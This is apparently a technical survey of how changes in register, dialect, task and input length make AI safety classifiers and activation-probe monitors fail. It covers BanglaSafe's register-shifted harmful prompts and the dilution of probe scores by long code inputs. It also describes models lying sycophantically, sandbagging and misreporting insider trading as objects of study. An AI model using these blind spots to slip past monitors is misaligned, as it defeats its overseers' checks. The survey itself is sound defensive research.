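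In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) counted flips this way to study chatbots that look up documents and add them to the user's question. They ran five guardrails, which are safety classifiers for a chatbot's inputs or outputs, on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those flips were from right to wrong. On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips were from right to wrong. The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", which made the guardrails worse on harmful questions and better on harmless ones. When the guardrails judged chatbots' answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, and 64% of the 150 flips that the team labelled by hand were from right to wrong.

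The team suggests that guardrails may associate informational prose with safe content, which would be a register shortcut, or may default to "safe" when the input is more complicated. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the team added text to the input instead of rewriting it.

A detector's error rate can stay the same while many of its individual verdicts change. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), language models judged whether 50 genuine gossip articles were fake, before and after the articles were rewritten in a hard-news register. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10% of them fake both times, but after the rewrite it corrected three of its five mistakes and made three new ones, a flip rate of 12%. GPT-5.2 corrected two mistakes and made seven new ones, so its false positive rate rose from 22% to 32%.

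McNemar's test, the standard test for paired verdicts, uses only the pairs whose verdict flipped and checks whether the flips split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split at least as uneven as seven to two occurs by chance about 18% of the time, so GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence that the hard-news register made it worse. Neither model improved overall, so the gossip register probably wasn't the main reason they classified these articles as untrustworthy.

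The baseline from rewording alone can be high. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses while trying to keep their meaning and tone, and separately rewrote responses in four new styles: legalese, Shakespearean, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They counted an original response as flipped if at least one of its rewrites got a different verdict, and grouped the responses by the detector's first score:

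| Detector | First verdict | Flipped, same tone | Flipped, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Confidently unsafe | 50% | 58% |
| | Ambiguous | 83% | 84% |
| | Confidently safe | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | Confidently unsafe | 60% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 24% | 69% |
| | Confidently safe | 0.06% | 19% |

Style most clearly affects responses that the detector had classified as safe with high confidence. The figures for this group are also the most reliable, since a rate of 0.06% requires well over a thousand responses. The groups classified as unsafe with high confidence were probably small, which may explain why Granite Guardian's figure fell from 60% to 20%.

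Counting a response as flipped if any of its rewrites flips also inflates the rate. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of flipping, independently of the others, a response with ten rewrites has a 65% chance of counting as flipped. Using one rewrite per register avoids this.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the detectors to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. On the new styles, this helped with confidently unsafe responses, but flips among confidently safe responses rose from 6.5% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. Their claim that the benefit carried over to the new styles is therefore only partly supported, and training on paraphrases in one register may do little to improve consistency in another.

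*Know Thy Judge* (2025) provides the best-controlled evidence that register affects detectors, because its rewriting barely changed human judgments of the texts. A language model rewrote other models' outputs as bullet points, news and stories. On the story versions, the share of unsafe outputs missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points for three detectors. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer unsafe outputs but flagged 6 points more of the safe ones. Bullet points made every detector slightly more accurate, and news had mixed effects. Storytelling probably moves a text along Biber's narrative dimension more than along Dimension 1, so an auditor who measured only involvement and density could miss this problem.

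*Style Over Substance* (2026) recommends publishing a flip rate next to any safety score. In its tests, adding one sentence that left the content unchanged flipped 8% to 20% of verdicts for some detectors. The detectors had different blind spots, so averaging results from studies that used different detectors would not remove the bias.

### BanglaSafe

Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested registers in Bengali, which has distinct varieties for formal and everyday use. Their benchmark, BanglaSafe, has 879 prompts that ask for harmful information in 17 categories, such as trafficking and financial fraud. People wrote 309 of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 570, which native speakers reviewed. The team gave all the prompts to 18 language models and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the 15,822 responses. A response counted as partly unsafe if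 it named methods or sources, and as fully harmful if it gave usable details such as prices or steps.

| Prompt | Number of prompts | Responses at least partly unsafe | Responses fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 173 | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher | 165 | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 174 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, casual message | 190 | 45.8% | 7.7% |
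| Bengali, official style | 177 | 55.7% | 14.0% |

These failures came from the models answering the prompts, not from detectors. The models gave unsafe or partly unsafe answers much more often to newspaper-style Bengali than to casual Bengali, a difference found in 17 of the 18 models. Most of the increase was in partly unsafe answers, and fully harmful answers were less common in every kind of Bengali than in English.

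To check the generated prompts, two native speakers separately labelled 143 of them, and agreed on the register of 93.7% and on whether 95.1% were harmful. But the prompts differed in more than register. The newspaper prompts present the request as reporting on a crime, while the casual ones present it as asking a peer for help, sometimes in an emergency. A model might answer the newspaper prompts because journalists write about crime, regardless of the grammar. The team read 200 unsafe or partly unsafe answers to newspaper prompts and found that 194 took the form of a newspaper article, which supports this explanation. Testing casual messages from a reporter and formal requests for personal help would separate the effect of register from the effect of the situation described.

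The comparison between languages has the same weakness. Islam and colleagues report that switching from English to Bengali raised unsafe answers by 13 points, but they compared direct English questions with newspaper-style Bengali. The direct English questions got about 5 points more unsafe answers than casual Bengali did.

BanglaSafe also has no harmless control prompts in either register, so nobody can tell from its results whether the models answer formal Bengali more readily in general. In one example, xAI's Grok 4.3 refused a casual question about how a trafficking ring operates but answered the formal version by describing patterns that human rights groups had documented. The judge labelled the answer partly unsafe, although a reporter or an aid worker might reasonably want it.

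### What the two detectors flagged

Islam and colleagues then ran two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, on the responses and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which two classifiers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at its usual rate but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa with the judge was 0.667 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.014 for Llama Guard 4.

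The team attributes this gap to Llama Guard 4's higher threshold for calling a response unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of responses, close to the share that the judge called fully harmful, while the judge called 53.6% at least partly unsafe.

We can check this explanation with arithmetic. If only the threshold differed, the judge would also have called unsafe every response that Llama Guard 4 flagged. Out of 1,000 responses, the two would disagree on 536 − 154 = 382, so their agreement rate *p*ₒ would be 0.618. Chance agreement is 0.154 × 0.536 + 0.846 × 0.464 = 0.475. Kappa would then be (0.618 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475), or about 0.27.

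| Per 1,000 responses | Both flag | Only Llama Guard 4 | Only the judge | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold differs | 154 | 0 | 382 | 464 | 0.27 |
| Flags are unrelated | 83 | 71 | 453 | 393 | 0 |
| Implied by the reported kappa | 86 | 68 | 450 | 396 | 0.014 |

A kappa of 0.014 means the judge labeled as unsafe about 56% of the responses that Llama Guard 4 flagged, hardly more than the 53.6% for all responses. The two flagged different items, and no threshold for the judge's labels would produce good agreement.

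According to the appendices, the kappa counts both partly unsafe and fully harmful responses as unsafe, as this calculation assumes. The kappa covers only the 12,279 responses that both classifiers scored, while the 53.6% comes from all 15,822, but this difference hardly matters. If the judge's rate on the shared responses were anywhere from 50% to 60%, a pure threshold difference would still allow a kappa of 0.22 to 0.31.

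The judge is also an imperfect standard. Two people who labelled 300 of the responses agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.586, and with the judge at 0.666 and 0.557. Random errors by the judge would lower the kappa of any detector, but gpt-oss-safeguard reached 0.667 on its own 10,207 shared responses. Llama Guard 4 may be applying a different policy, or it may perform poorly on these texts.

The team also ran both detectors on the prompts alone. All the prompts ask for something harmful, so the share that a detector flags is its recall:

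| Prompt | Prompts flagged: Llama Guard 4 | Prompts flagged: gpt-oss-safeguard | Responses flagged: Llama Guard 4 | Responses flagged: gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 92.5% | 99.4% | 18.9% | 54.0% |
| English, from a researcher | 51.5% | 90.2% | 3.3% | 59.9% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 96.6% | 90.1% | 22.4% | 74.4% |
| Bengali, casual message | 88.9% | 82.5% | 20.1% | 53.3% |
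| Bengali, official style | 75.7% | 83.9% | 11.2% | 69.4% |

Both detectors caught almost 8 percentage points more of the newspaper-style prompts than of the casual ones. Llama Guard 4 missed 6 of the 174 newspaper prompts and 21 of the 190 casual ones. The detectors therefore missed the most requests in a different register from the one in which models most often gave unsafe answers.

Formality alone can't explain the detectors' results. Newspaper and official Bengali are both formal, but Llama Guard 4 caught the most prompts in newspaper Bengali and, among the Bengali registers, the fewest in official Bengali. The official prompts name an organisation and cite laws, and the English researcher prompts also claim an institutional role. Llama Guard 4 may be treating that role as a sign of legitimate purpose. A single formality score would have grouped the newspaper and official prompts together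 and hidden the difference between them.

### Dialects

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) used the same method to study dialect in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They put English statements about minority groups into 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, and asked five language models to rate each version's toxicity from 1 to 5. When a model had rated the English statement 4 or 5, it rated the other versions lower about half the time, and often more than 70% of the time for Sotho and Kurdish. The models also sometimes rated harmless statements as more toxic than the English originals. Qwen2.5-7B did this for as many as 59% of them in Sotho, while GPT-4.1 usually did it for less than 10%.

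Part of this pattern would appear even if language had no effect. A statement that scored 5 in English can't score higher in Finnish, so random variation alone lowers the ratings of statements chosen for their high scores and raises the ratings of those chosen for their low scores. Ratings of English paraphrases would have shown how large this effect is.

Translation could also have made the statements milder. To test this, two bilingual people rated the toxicity of 100 statements in English and 100 in standard Bengali, and neither saw both versions of any statement. The averages were 2.51 and 2.46, so translation into Bengali barely changed the toxicity ratings, but the check didn't cover the other languages or the dialects. Software produced nearly all the dialect text, and only one set of recordings came from a real speaker.

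Faisal and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 had the most consistent ratings across dialects but agreed least with human ratings. A low flip rate therefore does not show that a detector's verdicts are correct.

Kim and colleagues included harmless prompts and found that different filters failed in different ways. They tested 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts, each in standard American English and five other varieties. The first column of figures shows the share of standard prompts that each filter flagged, and the others show the change in percentage points:

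| Filter and prompts | Standard | African American | Chicano | Singaporean | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, toxic | 71.6% | +16.5 | +4.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 | +1.6 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | +16.8 | +28.2 | +5.7 | +0.1 | −7.5 |
| LatentGuard, toxic | 37.3% | +15.1 | +7.9 | +4.7 | −2.7 | +4.4 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | +4.3 | −1.0 | +4.8 | −2.5 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI moderation, toxic | 30.0% | −3.1 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
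| OpenAI moderation, harmless | 0.2% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

NSFW-T raised many more false alarms for African American and Chicano English, while OpenAI's moderation service missed slightly more toxic prompts in those dialects. Kim and colleagues say LatentGuard over-flags toxic prompts, but toxic prompts should be flagged. For African American English, LatentGuard's recall rose by 15 points and its false positive rate by 4, which many operators would accept.

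Their most useful control was a set of prompts with random typing errors. They added errors until each prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured in a language model's internal representation of the text. The errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so unfamiliar spelling in general did not cause its false alarms. For OpenAI's service, though, the errors alone lowered recall by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for Jamaican English.

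The translations are a weak point. The team translated every prompt back into standard English with another model and found little change in toxicity or meaning. But in the representation they used to match the typing errors, the harmless Chicano English prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, barely above the 0.56 between two different prompts on the same subject. Those prompts also had the largest rise in false alarms. Some translations changed register too. The African American English version of a terse caption of a boy on a skateboard included "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Such slang and vagueness reflect informality as much as dialect.

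### Speech and changes of task

Voice-chat transcripts differ from forum comments in grammar, and they also lose the speaker's tone. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) studied this loss in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, using 1,954 short English and Spanish recordings. They compared a classifier that processes the audio with a version that processes only an automatic transcript. When a recording mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims, the version without audio produced more false alarms than usual, and the version with audio produced fewer.

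The transcripts were wrong for 21% of the recordings, but correcting them barely changed the false alarms on recordings that mentioned groups, so better transcription probably won't fix this problem for the games company. The company may not need audio either, because Detoxify, a classifier trained only on text, also had a low false positive rate, which fell when groups were mentioned. The classifier that did badly was trained on both audio and text and then run without the audio, which could be why it relied on group names. The team ran no significance tests and describes the work as exploratory.

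Changing what a model is asked to do can affect a safety score even more than changing the wording. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, took four safety benchmarks and asked five language models to summarise each input instead of responding to it. These are the shares of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs that each benchmark's own classifier counted as harmful:

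| Benchmark | Direct response | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | 8.0% | 62.5% |
| ToxiGen, hateful statements | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic inputs | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| HarmBench | 39.0% | 25.0% |

The classifiers' different standards probably explain much of this. DoNotAnswer measures refusals, so a neutral summary of a dangerous question counts against the model. A summary of a hateful statement tends to repeat the hate. HarmBench's classifier flags outputs that carry out a harmful request, which a summary seldom does. An incident report also partly summarizes abuse, so the company could see a similar jump in flags that has little to do with the report's grammar.

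Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the inputs to fit four subject areas, including finance and sport. The classifiers mostly flagged fewer of the resulting outputs, and the team concludes that specialist vocabulary easily fools them. But these were new outputs, which may have been less harmful. On HarmBench, for example, the harmful share of outputs from the language model Mistral-7B fell from 89% to 15% when the inputs were rewritten for finance. Testing a detector requires rewriting the text it scores, as *Know Thy Judge* did, rather than the prompt that produced that text.

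### Neither end is always the weak one

Detectors can be too harsh or too lenient on informal language. Older research suggests they are too harsh. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019, and all five labelled tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English. NSFW-T still shows this pattern. But OpenAI's moderation service missed more toxic prompts in the same dialect, and both detectors in BanglaSafe missed more casual prompts than newspaper-style ones. Among formal registers, Llama Guard 4 did very well on newspaper Bengali and poorly on official Bengali.

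Results on general language tasks are also mixed. *LoraxBench* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian languages, found that models consistently handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese, but found no consistent pattern in Sundanese or Madurese. It attributes this to people writing casual Javanese far more often, so that models are trained on more of it, while Sundanese and Madurese speakers use their formal registers more, including online.

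The register in which a detector does worst probably depends on its training text and how people labelled that text, so separate register profiles of the harmful and harmless training text are a better guide to its errors than how far the new text's register is from the training text's. Matched pairs, which put the same content in different registers, can test what those profiles predict before anyone labels a real transcript or report. But the pairs will contain only what their writers imagine a threatening report looks like, so the company will still need some real reports.

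## Monitors that read what a model writes or computes

Suppose the games company adds an AI assistant that answers players' support emails and an AI agent that investigates incident reports by searching chat logs and looking up accounts. The company wants to know whether the assistant abuses or lies to a player, or whether the agent does something nobody asked for. A monitor for these systems has to read model-written answers, logs of commands and their results, and perhaps the reasoning a model writes before it acts, none of which is in the training data of a classifier trained on forum comments.

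Logs are also hard to measure. A grammatical tagger built for prose will probably count most file names and commands as nouns, which makes a log look extremely dense. The company should score the prose and tool output separately.

A monitor could also use a probe, which reads the model's activations instead of its words. A probe might depend less on register, but it can still fail when the situation changes.

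### The register of model-written text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave language models the first 500 words of published British texts, from press reports to romance fiction, and had the models continue them. They used Nini's tagger to compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next, which keeps topic and genre roughly constant.

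Most models wrote more informational prose (Dimension 1) and less abstract prose (Dimension 5) than the human writers. The most consistent difference was on Dimension 3, where the models used more explicit references and fewer words like "here" and "yesterday" that depend on the situation. Narrative style hardly differed. The company's assistant will therefore probably write more densely and explicitly than a person would in the same context.

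Much of this seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without that training, Llama 3.1 wrote continuations that were about as close to the human ones as the two halves of a human text are to each other. Some of the assistant version's texts scored around −30 on Dimension 1, lower than typical official documents.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also affects register. With ChatGPT's original long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's register profile was closer to those of newer OpenAI models than to its own profile with a short prompt. So OpenAI could change its assistant's register by editing only the system prompt. The randomness setting had no systematic effect on register.

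The benchmark's scores divide the average change by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, so reading them as effect sizes can make a change seem larger than it is. With 500 texts, a change of 40 standard errors is only about 1.8 standard deviations. Milička and colleagues also report much larger changes in Czech than in English, but the Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score six, and the two collections may differ in size. The Czech result is plausible, though, because several models could not produce usable Czech. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones did not consistently imitate people better, so the company would have to measure its own assistant.

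The task can also set the register. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of options, such as which of two countries "has better vibes". The models chose either without context or while preparing a formal text (a news article or school essay) or an informal one (a Reddit post or vlog script).

The models' choices changed with the task. The team ranked 15 countries by how often each model chose them, then compared the average ranks of the Global North and Global South. On subjective questions, the gap changed by an average of 1.9 places from task to task, compared with 0.4 on factual questions such as which country has a higher life expectancy.

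The team did not measure grammar, and each task changed the audience and point of view along with the formality, so register may not have caused the different choices. But the result suggests that a new task can change both how a model writes and how often it does what the monitor is meant to detect, in which case covariate shift and prior shift would happen together.

### Hate detectors on model-written text

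Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 texts by six language models. They used six simple prompts about 34 identity groups, often adding a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. Members of the team labelled 3,641 of the texts hateful. These are the detectors' macro-F1 scores, with scores on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for comparison:

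| Detector | Human | OPT | Dolly2 | Baichuan2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.715 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.632 | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.595 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.543 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.700 | 0.584 |
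| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.687 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.787 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| HSBERT | 0.548 | 0.606 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.813 | 0.606 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.773 | 0.613 |

In 46 of the 48 combinations of detector and model, the detector did better on the model's text than on human posts. Several of these detectors were trained on human posts, so greater distance from the training text did not by itself mean worse performance. The detectors probably did better because the model-written texts were easier to classify. Six direct prompts produce fairly blatant hate, while real posts include jokes, allusions and remarks that depend on missing context.

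Every detector did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5, although TweetHate hardly changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, but Perspective's decline came mostly from false positives. It wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts, up from 18.5% for GPT-3.5. Combined with the macro-F1 scores, these rates imply that its recall on hate speech rose slightly, from about 0.94 to 0.98. The difference in class balance between the two models' texts accounts for only about 0.04 of Perspective's 0.257 drop in macro-F1.

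Profanity probably caused many of these false alarms. It appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, sometimes in enthusiastic praise of a group. GPT-4's texts also scored higher on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. A register profile might have picked up the longer words, but it would have missed the profanity, the more likely cause, because Biber's features do not include swearing.

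### How a linear probe works

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token it reads or writes. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. To train a linear probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a weight for each number so that harmful texts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

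In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe's score for a text of *n* tokens is

score = (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ + *b*

Here **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, **w** is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a tiny model has three activations per token and the weights are (1, −2, 0.5). A token with activations (2, 0, 2) scores 3, and a token with (1, 1, 0) scores −1. Their average is 1, so if *b* is −0.5, the text scores 0.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.62. The model has already computed the activations, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

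Activations carry information about register as well as meaning, so a probe can learn a register shortcut like any other classifier. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) found evidence of register information in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "sick". They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features with only a few active at once, to list the 100 features most associated with slang in each language.

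Nine features at one layer and ten at a deeper one appeared in all three lists. When the team shuffled the slang labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was seven. Adding the shared features' average direction to the model's activations made its writing less formal in all three languages and in six others, including Japanese and Amharic.

This shared direction is only part of how the model represents slang, because about 210 features at each layer appeared in just one language's list. The slang and literal sentences also differed in meaning and mood, and slang is only one aspect of informal register. An auditor could still use the direction to check whether a harm probe's scores rise when text becomes more informal, though nobody has published such a test.

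### Lies that the probes missed

The clearest evidence on where probes fail comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, who trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect false statements. They used five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
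- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

They also tested two kinds of lying that depend on what the user wants. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. The team first asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest version, the expert stated the model's original answer.

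In expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | New examples of the same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
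| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | New examples of each kind | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four. They did little better than guessing on the two kinds of lying that depend on the user. The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 means that it tended to rank statements backwards, as it would if it had partly learned to flag true statements. This is partly concept shift, since the definition of a lie had changed.

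Training on all the kinds together solved the problem, so the model's activations do contain a direction that works for all of them, though a probe trained on one kind doesn't find it. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

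### Comparing two probes

To explain which probes transferred, the team compared each probe's weights with those of a probe trained on the target data. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It treats all 8,192 activations equally, but the activations in these experiments effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions, so differences between the weights along other directions hardly affect any score.

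Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. If **w**_A and **w**_B are the two lists of weights and **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations on the target data, then

similarity = **w**_Aᵀ **Σ** **w**_B / (√(**w**_Aᵀ **Σ** **w**_A) √(**w**_Bᵀ **Σ** **w**_B))

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes is the ordinary correlation between their scores on the target texts. Suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is (100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.60. The probes mostly agree because the first activation, which they weight equally, varies much more than the second. Plain cosine similarity ignores these variances. It is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, which wrongly suggests that the probes nearly always disagree.

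Across pairs of datasets, this similarity predicted the AUROC on the target with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.56 for plain cosine similarity. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance between text collections, this similarity compares two probes and multiplies by the covariance matrix instead of its inverse.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the result with three models and 24 datasets. R² was above 0.93 in every condition, while for plain cosine similarity it fell as low as 0.06. They also explained why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the difference between the first probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common, the scores follow bell curves and the target classes are easy to separate, then

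AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) and similarity ≈ *s*/√(4 + *s*²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both curves level off as *s* grows, and they do so at nearly the same rate:

| *s* | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Over this range, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.58 × similarity, so an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09. The relationship weakens if the classes are very unequal, as they are in most live traffic.

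The main limitation is that the second probe requires labelled target data, and anyone with those labels can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The similarity therefore explains transfer very well but can't be used to predict it for a new, unlabelled target. The follow-up suggests that methods for finding a probe direction without labels might remove this limitation, but did not test them.

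Unlike the probes, register features need no labels, but they describe only the surface of the text, where the lies that the probes missed are almost invisible. In the sycophancy data, the honest and dishonest versions of an exchange differ only in the user's stated answer and the model's reply. For example, "I believe the best answer is (D)" has the same grammar as "I believe the best answer is (A)."

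The probes' failure on the expectation-inverted data is even harder to predict from register. The model's words there are short factual statements, much like the probes' training data, so a register distance based on them would be small, but the AUROC was near 0.55. The ethical examples were more distinctive in form, with the user describing an action and the model saying "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", yet the probes transferred well to them. Nobody has calculated register distances for these datasets, but they would probably give the wrong order for how badly the probes fail.

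The failures depend on the social situation, meaning whom the model is talking to and what that person expects and wants to hear. According to Biber and Conrad, a change of situation normally changes the grammar, which is why register features are useful. Here the grammar hardly changed when the situation did, so an auditor should record the situation separately. For example, the company's assistant might face pressure to tell an angry player that a refund is on its way.

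A measure of the text also can't show differences between models. Probes trained on all the truth types except ethical detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The difference reflects how each model represents lying. Updating a model can break a probe for the same reason.

### Surface cues and scarce examples

A probe may fail because it relies on surface cues from its training data even when the same activations contain better information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on lies told in role-play and tested them on two other kinds of deception: a model's report to its manager after trading on inside information, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

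They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then trained probes on only some of those directions. To choose the directions without target data, they had a language model read the texts at both extremes of each one, describe the difference and rate how likely it was to carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 directions that got the highest rating twice. For comparison, they used a search program to choose directions based on labelled target data.

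| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. The directions that the original probe relied on most did not transfer well, and seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing data. This fits the shortcut explanation, although the study covers only one small model and one source dataset. An auditor could test register in a similar way by removing the directions most correlated with Dimension 1 and checking whether transfer improves.

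A shortage of harmful examples can make such shortcuts more likely. The company may have thousands of ordinary agent logs and only three of misbehavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam email using one to ten spam examples. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093 at a false positive rate of 1%.

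That benefit did not clearly carry over to a different register. When the team tested the same probes on text messages, the extra ordinary emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 spam messages in training, the extra emails slightly lowered both measures. A probe trained on many ordinary emails may learn what normal email looks like without learning much about normal text messages.

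Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Results got worse when they multiplied the number by 10 or 20, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. If a model writes most of the harmful examples and people write all the harmless ones, register almost determines the label. The company can reduce this risk by having the same model write harmless examples too.

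### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of code.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged |
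|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The basic linear probe missed one in seven short attacks and nearly every long one. Averaging scores across tokens can explain this. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5. In a prompt with 900,000 other tokens, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 the prompt would score without the request.

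An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but in very long inputs it still gave the harmful tokens too little. Using the highest score from any short stretch of text avoids this dilution but gives a long input many more chances to trigger a false alarm, as happened with the linear probe that used a moving average. Combining attention with ten-token windows kept both missed harmful inputs and false alarms low. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

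This failure has little to do with the wording of the request, which can be the same in a short input or a long one. A register profile averaged over the whole input would have the same weakness as the linear probe, because the code would outweigh the request. The company's agent logs could easily be long enough for this to matter, so both the monitor and the register measurements should work on short sections of a log.

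### From simple lies to agent logs

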